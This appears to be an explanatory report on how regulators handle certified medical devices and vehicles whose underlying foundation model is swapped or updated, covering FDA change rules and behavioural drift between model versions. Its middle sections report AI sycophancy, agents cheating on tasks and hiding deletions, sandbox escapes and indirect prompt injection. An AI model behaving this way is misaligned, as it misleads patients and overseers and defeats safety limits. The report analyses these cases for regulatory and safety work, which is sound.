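# Regulating certified products whose underlying foundation model keeps changing

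## What is certified, and how can the model inside change afterwards?

In much of the world, a company needs approval from an authority or an independent assessor before it can sell a car or any but the simplest medical devices. The approval applies to a particular design and software version, documented with test results and a stated use. If the maker later changes the product, the rules determine whether the approval still holds.

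Some of these certified products now contain a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. Language models such as GPT and Claude are familiar examples. The company that develops the model (the model supplier) is often not the company legally responsible for the device or vehicle (the product maker), and the supplier updates, replaces and retires its models on its own schedule. A product can therefore still hold a valid approval after the model inside it has changed or been replaced. Regulators must decide when such a change requires re-verification, meaning new tests that the product still meets the requirements for its approval, and who must carry out those tests.

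### What an approval covers

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this as the general purpose of the product, judged by the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. The same language model can be part of a scheduling tool, which is not a medical device, and a tool that suggests diagnoses, which is. The FDA approves the device rather than the model itself. Its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that foundation models generally have no medical purpose of their own, and that FDA oversight begins when a maker builds one into a product with a medical purpose.

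The FDA reviews medical devices itself, by a route that depends on risk and precedent. High-risk devices need premarket approval. Devices of low to moderate risk go through premarket notification, known as 510(k), if a comparable device is already lawfully on the market, and through a "De Novo" request if none is. The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt from review. In December 2025, the agency cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, through the 510(k) route. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such submissions, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a deterministic protocol, supervised by a clinician.

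In the European Union the assessor is usually a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to assess products before they receive a CE mark. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* explains that software counts as a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The manufacturer writes technical documentation and runs a quality system, and for all but the lowest risk class the notified body examines both and issues a certificate. The manufacturer must also define, estimate and reduce the device's risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this duty fits badly with a model whose abilities extend far beyond the stated medical task, because the manufacturer has to consider risks from capabilities it did not ask for.

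For vehicle type approval, the maker presents documents and a representative vehicle to a national approval authority, and a designated test organisation checks them against separate regulations on braking, steering, lighting, driver assistance and much else. The authority approves the type, and every vehicle produced afterwards must match it. Other EU states accept the approval, and countries that apply the same United Nations regulation recognise approvals under it. Several of these regulations cover an AI model that steers the car, but possibly none cover one that only chats with the driver. The United States has no equivalent step. Makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator steps in afterwards through investigations and recalls.

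### From the model supplier to the patient or driver

The supply chain has four links. The model supplier trains the model. The product maker adapts it, adds other software around it and obtains the approval. An operator, such as a hospital or a fleet company, puts the product to use. The last link is the patient or driver, who usually doesn't know which model version is running. (A private motorist is both operator and driver.) The FDA observed in 2024 that device makers may struggle to learn a model's architecture, training methods or training data from its developer. Operators know even less, but they have a part in monitoring the product. *Managing changes to medical devices after adoption*, NHS guidance for British health services, makes surveillance after sale the developer's legal duty and asks the adopting organisation to support it.

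How much control the product maker has depends on where the model comes from and whose computers run it.

Some makers train their own foundation models. Aidoc, whose software flags urgent findings on CT scans, built one called CARE1 and has obtained several FDA clearances based on it. No outside company can alter such a model, but a different team inside the firm can, so the people responsible for the approval depend on internal change control.

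Other makers download open weights. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's output, and some suppliers publish theirs, including those of Llama and Qwen. A maker that runs a copy on its own servers decides when that copy changes, even if the supplier has long since replaced that version. The maker also has to keep the service running.

In the remaining arrangement, the device reaches the model through a supplier's interface (an API). It sends a request over the network to the supplier's servers, which run the model and return the answer, so the weights never leave the supplier. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* points out that such closed models often come without documentation of how they are trained and updated, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that vendors sometimes withhold even a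 fine-grained version identifier.

Assessors disagree about whether a medical device may depend on such an interface. In OpenRegulatory's *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025), the consultant Oliver Eidel recounts informal talks with European auditors. Some regarded the interface as one more external software library, while others rejected it because the maker would lack full control of development. Eidel sides firmly with the first group because self-hosted models tend to perform worse and small firms run servers less reliably than large suppliers. His evidence is a handful of anonymous conversations, so it shows that auditors disagree but gives little indication of how common each view is.

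It is also hard to tell from public records which arrangement a device uses. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) linked 14 FDA-authorised devices to foundation models or their typical architectures, but only two of the FDA's published summaries contained the phrase "foundation model". The paper inferred eight of the 14 links from press releases, research papers or a product's breadth. One of those eight devices, Paige Prostate, runs on an older design, according to Innolitics itself. The true number could be higher or lower than 14.

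### How the model can change

The simplest change is a model swap, in which the product maker replaces the foundation model with a newer version or another supplier's model. The maker decides when this happens, provided it has requested a specific version. Suppliers offer pinned versions, which are dated releases such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" that they undertake not to alter until retirement. The short name without a date is an alias that points to a dated version, as a user explains in the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*. The supplier chooses which version the alias points to, so a maker that builds on the alias could receive a different model without changing its own code.

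Pinning works only until the supplier retires the version, and a medical device can stay in use for many years. Eidel's article of November 2025 gave two examples of pinned versions that a device maker could rely on, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but said that a model might disappear in "2 years or so". Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 lasted about half that time. *Model deprecations* records that it went out of service on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-2025-08-07.

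The supplier alone decides when to retire a model, but both companies publish the date in advance and email customers who are using the model. Makers that reach a model through a cloud platform may still miss the warning. Anthropic tells these customers to check the dates that apply to them and not to rely on an email, and some platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, set their own schedules. Requests to a retired model fail, so a maker that overlooks the date will soon find out.

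Changes in how a supplier serves a model are harder to detect. The weights stay the same while the supplier adjusts how long the model reasons before it answers, how long an answer may be, or which filters block a request or a reply. Suppliers announce some of these changes. Anthropic, for instance, has removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the output is, from the latest version of its interface. Its newer models reject any non-default value even through older versions. A maker that had fixed the temperature to make its tests more repeatable loses that control when it moves to a newer model. A supplier can change a safety filter without notice, and the product maker would have to infer the change from odd results.

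The system prompt can also change while the model's weights stay the same. It consists of hidden instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's words, and a few lines can alter the model's tone, the length of its answers or its willingness to help. A maker that calls the model directly writes its own system prompt, but one that builds on a supplier's finished assistant also gets the supplier's, which it may never see.

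Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code underwent both kinds of change in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the screen appear frozen. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt edits, this instruction made the tool write worse code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Users complained for six weeks, during which the model's weights did not change. Anthropic later wrote that its internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. A device maker that called the models through the API would not have been affected, because the faults were in the Claude Code product. But even with complete access to its own system, Anthropic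 needed weeks to trace a decline that users had already noticed, and an outside product maker would have had far less information.

Fine-tuning makes a product further dependent on its base model. The maker trains a general model a little more on its own examples, such as well-written discharge letters, and the result works only on that model. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, the versions fine-tuned from it shut down too. The maker then has to repeat the training on a new base model, and it cannot know without testing whether the same examples will produce the same behaviour. Sometimes it cannot repeat the training. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

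Product makers also change their own prompts, document retrieval and guardrails, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) includes these among the changes that concern the FDA. The company that holds the approval makes these changes itself, but detecting changes made by the supplier is an open problem. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency has asked the public which contracts and technical controls would let product makers notice and respond to supplier changes.

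### Behaviour as distinct from accuracy

A change to the model may add or remove knowledge. It may also alter how the model behaves with the same knowledge. Alignment-relevant behaviour means how a model pursues goals and treats instructions, limits and people. It includes flattery, deception, cheating on tasks, unsafe compliance and needless refusal.

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis tells a medication assistant that she takes her methotrexate every morning, and asks for a daily reminder. The normal schedule is once a week, and daily doses can kill. One model corrects her and urges her to call her doctor or pharmacist at once. Another sets up the daily reminder, because she sounded certain and its training favoured agreeable replies. This second model still always gives the weekly schedule when a tester asks for it directly, so it scores the same as the first on a test of drug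 knowledge.

Similarly, a car's driver-monitoring system might correctly detect drowsiness, but the driver tells the voice assistant that he feels fine and wants the warnings off until he gets home. The danger is that the assistant may let his instruction override a safety limit.

Accuracy, by contrast, is how often the output is right where a right answer exists. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which invites comment and sets no policy, largely separates the two. Among the ten test elements that Innolitics lists from the paper, knowledge of guidelines and dose calculation come under clinical proficiency, while resistance to over-reassurance and staying within scope under emotional pressure come under safety. Refusing too much also counts as a safety failure. The categories overlap in places, since the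 paper treats false confidence about outdated medical information as a safety failure, though it is partly a fault of knowledge. The distinction still matters because a maker that repeats only its accuracy tests after a model swap would pass both methotrexate assistants. Much of this behaviour comes with the model. Hall Render notes that third-party models may influence refusals and content policies, which the device maker did not write.

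### Why older rules assumed that only the maker changes the product

For most of the history of device regulation, the assumption was true. A maker bought a component or a software library, tested it, built it in and shipped the product. If the supplier later revised the part, the revision went into new units only after the maker had accepted it, and units already in hospitals and garages did not change.

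Regulators applied the same idea to AI. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, describes AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation, with controlled validation for any later modification. In November 2024 the FDA said it had not yet authorised a device with an "unlocked" model, meaning one that keeps learning in use. In Eidel's experience, European practice is to treat any update of the weights as a new product release.

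The assumption fails when a device uses a model through a supplier's interface, because one change on the supplier's servers can reach every device in use at once, including those sold years ago. In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national authorities coordinate their approaches, published a draft titled *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. The draft lists worse performance after changes in third-party general-purpose models among the risks a maker should manage. It recommends the established practices for "software of unknown provenance", a category for ready-made software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device. Those practices suit a library that the maker installs and keeps, but they help less when the maker has no copy of the model.

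*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes a hypothetical case in which a supplier retrains its foundation model and a hospital's triage tool begins to rank and escalate patients differently, although nobody at the hospital has done anything. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that, under the FDA's quality rules, a design change is what triggers verification after release. If the product maker hasn't changed its design or heard from the supplier, nothing prompts it to test again.

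## How much does behaviour change when the model is replaced?

Behaviour can change a great deal, sometimes while average test scores barely move. Most of the evidence comes from general chatbots and from agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. It shows what can go wrong when a model is replaced, but it isn't enough to predict how a particular medical device or car would change.

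### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on seven kinds of task, including maths, sensitive questions, programming and US medical licence questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. It also answered fewer sensitive questions and opinion surveys and made more formatting mistakes in code, but it improved on questions that require combining several facts. GPT-3.5, by contrast, got better at identifying primes and worse at combining facts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found that GPT-4 had become less able to follow users' instructions, which they saw as a common factor behind many of the changes.

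Much of the press and public took the study as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that it showed a change in behaviour but no loss of ability. At that point the maths test used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases, both versions listed the divisors to check but gave an answer without doing the arithmetic. The programming result had a similar explanation. The June version added ordinary text around its code, and the study failed any answer that would not run exactly as given, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

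In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished two stages of training. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and which suppliers do not repeat. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, costs much less and happens regularly. It strongly affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. They therefore expected a model's capabilities to stay roughly constant from one update to the next while its behaviour varied.

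Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation may be incomplete. The 84% and 51% figures come from a later version of the study, which included composite numbers. If about half the numbers were composite, a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored only about 50%, so the March version must have been doing something better. The choice of numbers could account for the difference, because they left out composites with a factor below 30, which are easy to spot.

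The dispute about GPT-4's intelligence matters less to a product maker than to the people who were arguing about it. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that changed behaviour and lost ability can affect users in much the same way, and that software built on the model might break. If a device passes the model's answer to a program that expects only a number, a sentence added around the number is enough to cause a fault.

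Other measurements from that year also showed both gains and losses. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months and found that its score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Its score for recognising emotions in text rose from 25% in June to 29% in July, then returned to 25% by September. The researchers had to infer from the jumps in scores when OpenAI might have changed the model. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

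### Negative flips

An average score can rise while the model starts to fail on cases it used to handle. Such a case, right under the old model and wrong under the new one, is a negative flip. Suppose a maker tests both models on the same 1,000 cases and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
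| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new model corrects 70 of the old model's errors (7% of all cases) and makes 50 new ones (5%), called negative flips. Accuracy therefore rises from 90% to 92% (90 − 5 + 7), but 50 of the new model's 80 errors are ones the old model did not make.

The two accuracy figures alone would not have shown this, because they determine only the difference between corrections and negative flips, which is two percentage points. Negative flips could be anywhere from zero to 8% of cases, since the new model gets only 8% wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, the expected share would be 90% of 8%, or 7.2%. The 5% in the example is therefore unremarkable for two models that share some but not all weaknesses.

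New errors can do more harm than old ones because people have adapted to the old ones. For example, a hospital's tool for drafting discharge letters might often get children's doses wrong, so the nurses check every one. After the model is replaced, the tool gets children's doses right but sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names, and nobody is checking for that. The new errors may also fall mostly on one group of patients, whose care then gets worse even though the tool is more accurate on average.

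GPT-4's answers about whether numbers are prime are an extreme example. On a test with equal numbers of primes and the composites that Narayanan and Kapoor chose, the March and June versions would both have scored about 50%, but nearly every answer would have changed.

The same arithmetic applies to alignment-relevant behaviour. A model and its replacement might each refuse 5% of patients' questions but refuse different ones. A maker has to run both models on identical cases to find these differences. Some of the differences will be noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs.

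### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented change in alignment-relevant behaviour came from an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update, describes in detail what went wrong.

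The cause was how OpenAI trained the update. After teaching a model with example answers, OpenAI has it respond to many prompts and scores the responses with several "reward signals", such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. The update also included changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

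This model went through four kinds of check before its release. The first was automated tests of maths, programming, chat quality and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The second was safety tests, and those that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, but mainly to follow progress over time.

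OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Those with the new model seemed to like it. Like the new reward signal, this check depended on what pleased users, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased them too much.

The only warning came from experienced staff who talk to the model before each release, some of whom reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

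OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the unintended behaviour quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, ChatGPT's users had used the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

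OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to announce small updates too.

A medical device that requested a pinned version of GPT-4o would presumably not have received the update, which OpenAI describes as a change to ChatGPT. Its maker could still encounter the same fault later, when moving to a newer version by choice or because OpenAI retires the old one. The maker might well miss the fault, because the model would pass tests of medical knowledge and trial users would be happy with it.

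### How far current models differ

OpenAI's account contains no measurement of how much more sycophantic GPT-4o became. Models can now be compared on another alignment-relevant behaviour, cheating on tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

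| Model | Supplier | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A company that replaced GPT-6.2 Astra with Gemini 4 Neon would get a model that cheated ten times as often in this test. Models from the same supplier differ too. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. But replacing a model can also reduce cheating. The rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and was more than 50 percentage points lower for Gemini 4 Neon than for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences between models mean little because the margins of error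 are wide, for example from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

The ranking also depends on which behaviour is tested. Gray Swan separately tests indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads, hoping it will obey them. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant in these tests. A maker that switched from OpenAI to Google might therefore get a product that resists planted instructions better but cheats more. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

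Anthropic's own tests show a large improvement within one model family. The company placed each model in a sandbox, a closed test environment, that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also attributes the finding to Anthropic's controlled tests. The drop is too large to dismiss, although some of it could reflect the model detecting that it is being tested.

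An overall rating can also reveal little about specific behaviours. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it described the model's general level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception and cooperation with misuse, as low and similar to that of the older Opus 4.8. A product maker that relied on this summary would not have expected the model to leave its sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Not every measure improved with each new version, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, released between the two, had mixed results against Mythos 5 on the company's standard safety evaluations.

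Differences in training may help explain why models of similar ability behave so differently. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations, where no prompt had told the models to cheat. It used another language model to read the full record of each run and flag any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. The news site The Decoder reports that every leading model in the comparison tried to cheat, and quotes the institute's conclusion that this behaviour depends substantially on training methods, including alignment training, and not only on the model's capability. A more capable replacement therefore won't necessarily behave better or worse.

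The models also cheated in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet for answers, while Anthropic's Claude models got around the sandbox's restrictions. If a maker changes supplier, a test suite built around the old model's faults could therefore miss those of the new one.

Cheating can distort measurements of performance as well. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports results from 22 models that the security company Dreadnode tested on a set of hacking exercises. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. If a product scored higher after a model swap, its maker would have to check whether the new model had cheated.

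None of these experiments involved a medical device or a vehicle. The agents tested had tools, files and network access, but a product that summarises consultations may have nothing to tamper with. The 8.0% rate in Gray Swan's scenarios is therefore not an estimate of how often a device built on Gemini 4 Neon would misbehave in consultations. The results are most relevant to products that act for the user, for example by ordering tests, changing settings or updating records. For other products, they are mainly evidence that two capable models can behave very differently under the same instructions.

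### Do prompts, filters and fine-tuning carry over?

After replacing the model, a product maker can usually copy its prompt and filters to the new one in minutes, but they may not have the same effects.

The clearest difference between models is in how they respond to prompts. In Dreadnode's study, each model attempted 23 tasks under three conditions: the ordinary prompt, a prompt that told it to solve the challenge legitimately, and a stricter one that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With the added instructions, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more often with the instructions than without them. With 23 runs per model and prompt, an increase in any one model could be chance. Even so, a maker cannot assume that a warning that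 restrained the old model will restrain the new one. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, so a prompt may suppress the fault its author had in mind but leave room for another.

A prompt that works on one version of a model can fail on the next. When asked to "think step by step", the March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, but the June version often answered only yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later concluded that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability. A device maker can adjust its prompts, but its old test results will then apply to neither the new prompt nor the new model.

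The maker's filters outside the model will still run after the model is replaced, but they may not suit the new model's output. For example, a filter that catches unsafe advice by its typical wording is tuned to the old model, and could miss the same advice if the new model phrases it more gently.

The supplier's own filters can change with the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so it can block a question that Mythos answers (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Pogorelec reports that in early testing in Anthropic's own applications, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the protection equally robust. For a product in medical research, the change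 might mean fewer pointless refusals, but the refusals recorded in earlier tests would no longer describe how the product behaves.

When Fable's filter blocks a biology request, Anthropic answers it with the older Opus 5. It uses Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests. A maker that tested only requests that passed the filter would have missed some of the answers its users could receive.

Fine-tuning carries over least, because the maker has to repeat it and the outcome depends on the new base model's existing tendencies. In the GPT-4o update, a training signal meant to make the model more helpful weakened a restraint that earlier training had put in place, even though OpenAI had far more resources than a device maker. A device maker could cause a similar problem by fine-tuning on conversations that patients rated highly. Patients may give good ratings to reassurance, so the model could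 learn to reassure people who should see a doctor.

Fine-tuning can also have side effects beyond the behaviour in the training data. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. The experiments did not involve medical fine-tuning, so they do not show how often a maker's narrow, well-meant training would cause such trouble. They are still a reason for the maker to test the fine-tuned model for more than the skill it was meant to learn, and to repeat those tests on each new base model, because a training recipe that was harmless on the old model is untested on its replacement.

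## When does the FDA require a new review of a changed device?

The maker of a 510(k) device needs a new clearance before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker itself decides whether a change meets this standard, and replacing the foundation model often will. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without a new submission if they pass the agreed tests. It is doubtful whether such a plan can cover a foundation model that nobody has built yet.

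### The test for 510(k) devices

A federal regulation requires a new clearance when a change to a device could have a significant effect, and FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how this test applies to software. Improvements count as well as harms, so a maker that changes its software to achieve significantly better clinical results will probably need a new clearance. If the maker's risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the maker needs clearance even if every later test goes well. If the assessment finds no such possibility, the maker still runs its usual tests and assesses the change again if a result is unexpected.

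The FDA turns the test into a series of questions:

| Question about the change | If the answer is yes |
| --- | --- |
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Document the change |
| Does it only return the device to the specification last cleared? | Document the change |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | New 510(k) likely |
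| Does it create, alter or call for a safeguard against serious harm? | New 510(k) likely |
| Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) likely |

If the answer to all five is no, the maker usually records its reasoning and goes ahead without contacting the FDA. An inspector can ask for those records later. The maker must compare the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, not just the previous one, because a series of small changes can add up to a significant one.

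Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples are relevant to a model swap. In one, a patient monitor contains another company's module for measuring blood oxygen. The supplier revises the sensor without affecting the module's specifications, and the monitor's software needs a small change to recognise the new version number. The monitor's maker only has to document the change. In the other, a maker improves an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The change affects how many it detects and how many false alarms it raises, so the maker needs a new 510(k).

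A foundation model is like the oxygen module in that another company often supplies and revises it. But if it does the device's clinical work, it is more like the heart rhythm algorithm. The maker could also check the new version of the oxygen module against specifications, but a language model has none for most of what it might tell a patient.

In the medication assistant described earlier, the new model accepts a patient's request for a dangerous daily methotrexate reminder. Switching models does more than strengthen security or restore an old specification, so the answer to the first two questions is no. The answer to the third depends on the rest of the device. If separate software blocks daily methotrexate reminders regardless of the model's output, the cleared device already controls this risk. If the only protection was the old model's tendency to correct patients, the maker probably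 needs a new 510(k). It probably also needs one if it has to rewrite a prompt or filter that protects patients from serious harm.

The FDA adds that completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a new 510(k) even if the maker's claims and the known risks stay the same, because the rewrite could affect performance indirectly. Replacing the model that performs a device's clinical function is at least as big a change. A replacement is less likely to require a new 510(k) when the model has a minor role, such as giving a finished report plainer headings.

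This test can miss a risk that the maker hasn't thought of. If nobody at the company has considered that a model might change its answer when a patient confidently disagrees, the danger won't be in the company's risk file, and accuracy tests won't reveal it. The maker could then conclude in good faith that it doesn't need a new review.

The FDA also expects makers to know which versions of ready-made software their devices contain, even if the 510(k) did not list them. This would be difficult for a maker that requests a model by an undated alias.

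High-risk devices with premarket approval are subject to a stricter test. Unless an exception applies, their makers need approval of a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect isn't significant. Makers report other changes to the FDA periodically. The 510(k) test generally applies to changes in devices that entered the market through a De Novo request.

### How often makers updated AI devices

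Before these plans came into use, few makers reported retraining their models. For *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues searched FDA records up to July 2023 for successive versions of the same AI device. They counted an authorisation as an update if the maker had compared the new device with one of its own earlier AI devices in the same product category. Of 416 devices, 101 had at least one update, but makers reported retraining on new data for only six.

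Makers more often added functions. Updates to 55 devices gave the model a new or additional prediction task, such as finding fractures in ankles and elbows as well as wrists. Another 21 devices accepted new kinds of input, and 13 had a new model design or architecture. These 13 are the closest historical parallel to a model swap, and all went through a new FDA authorisation. However, the examples in the study are mostly tools for narrow tasks such as reading scans, not general language models.

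The true number of retrained devices is probably higher than six. Another 22 devices had model changes that their makers did not explain, and some of these may have involved retraining. The count also includes only updates that led to a new authorisation, so it misses any retraining that a maker judged too minor for a new 510(k) and recorded only in its own files.

The median time from one authorisation to the next was 17 months. Wu and colleagues estimated that about 20% of devices are updated in some way within two years, and 1.4% report retraining.

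### How a predetermined change control plan works

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA proposed advance plans for changes to AI devices in 2019 because it expected these devices, unlike most hardware, to change after review. Congress authorized such plans in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Under that section, a maker needs no new 510(k) or supplement for a change that is consistent with its authorised plan. The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker cannot get an inadequate product onto the market by promising to improve it. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the earlier device the maker compared it with to obtain clearance. Other makers that use a device with a plan as their own predicate must compare their product with the version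 the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under the plan.

The law covers every type of device, and plans are voluntary. For AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to include in a plan. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same three main parts. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that takes another approach must still satisfy the law.

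The maker submits the plan as part of an application for the device. If the device is already on the market, adding a plan requires a new application. The FDA doesn't accept a first plan through a Special 510(k), a route for changes to a maker's own device. In a webinar on the guidance (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025), the agency's Jessica Paulsen said this would be difficult because reviewers need so much information. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) calls the exclusion unfortunate. A maker may later be able to use a Special 510(k) to amend a plan.

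The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists the maker's intended changes. The FDA recommends limiting the number of changes and making each specific enough to test. The maker states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make each change, and whether every device will receive the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind to improve performance, and making the device compatible with another make of scanner. A plan can also cover retraining for a group of patients within the approved population for whom the maker previously had too little data.

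In the second part, the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will develop, test and release each change. The maker first describes how it will collect examples that represent the device's patients, establish the correct answers, and keep test cases away from the people and processes developing the model. If developers tune a model on its own test cases, it will look better in testing than it is.

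The protocol then covers retraining, including what will trigger it and which parts of the model may change. A maker that plans to alter the architecture, for example by adding layers to a neural network, must justify each alteration.

For performance evaluation, the maker sets the study design, measurements, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares the changed device with both the original and the most recent version. The comparison with the original keeps small losses from adding up. If each version could be two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could lower performance by ten points.

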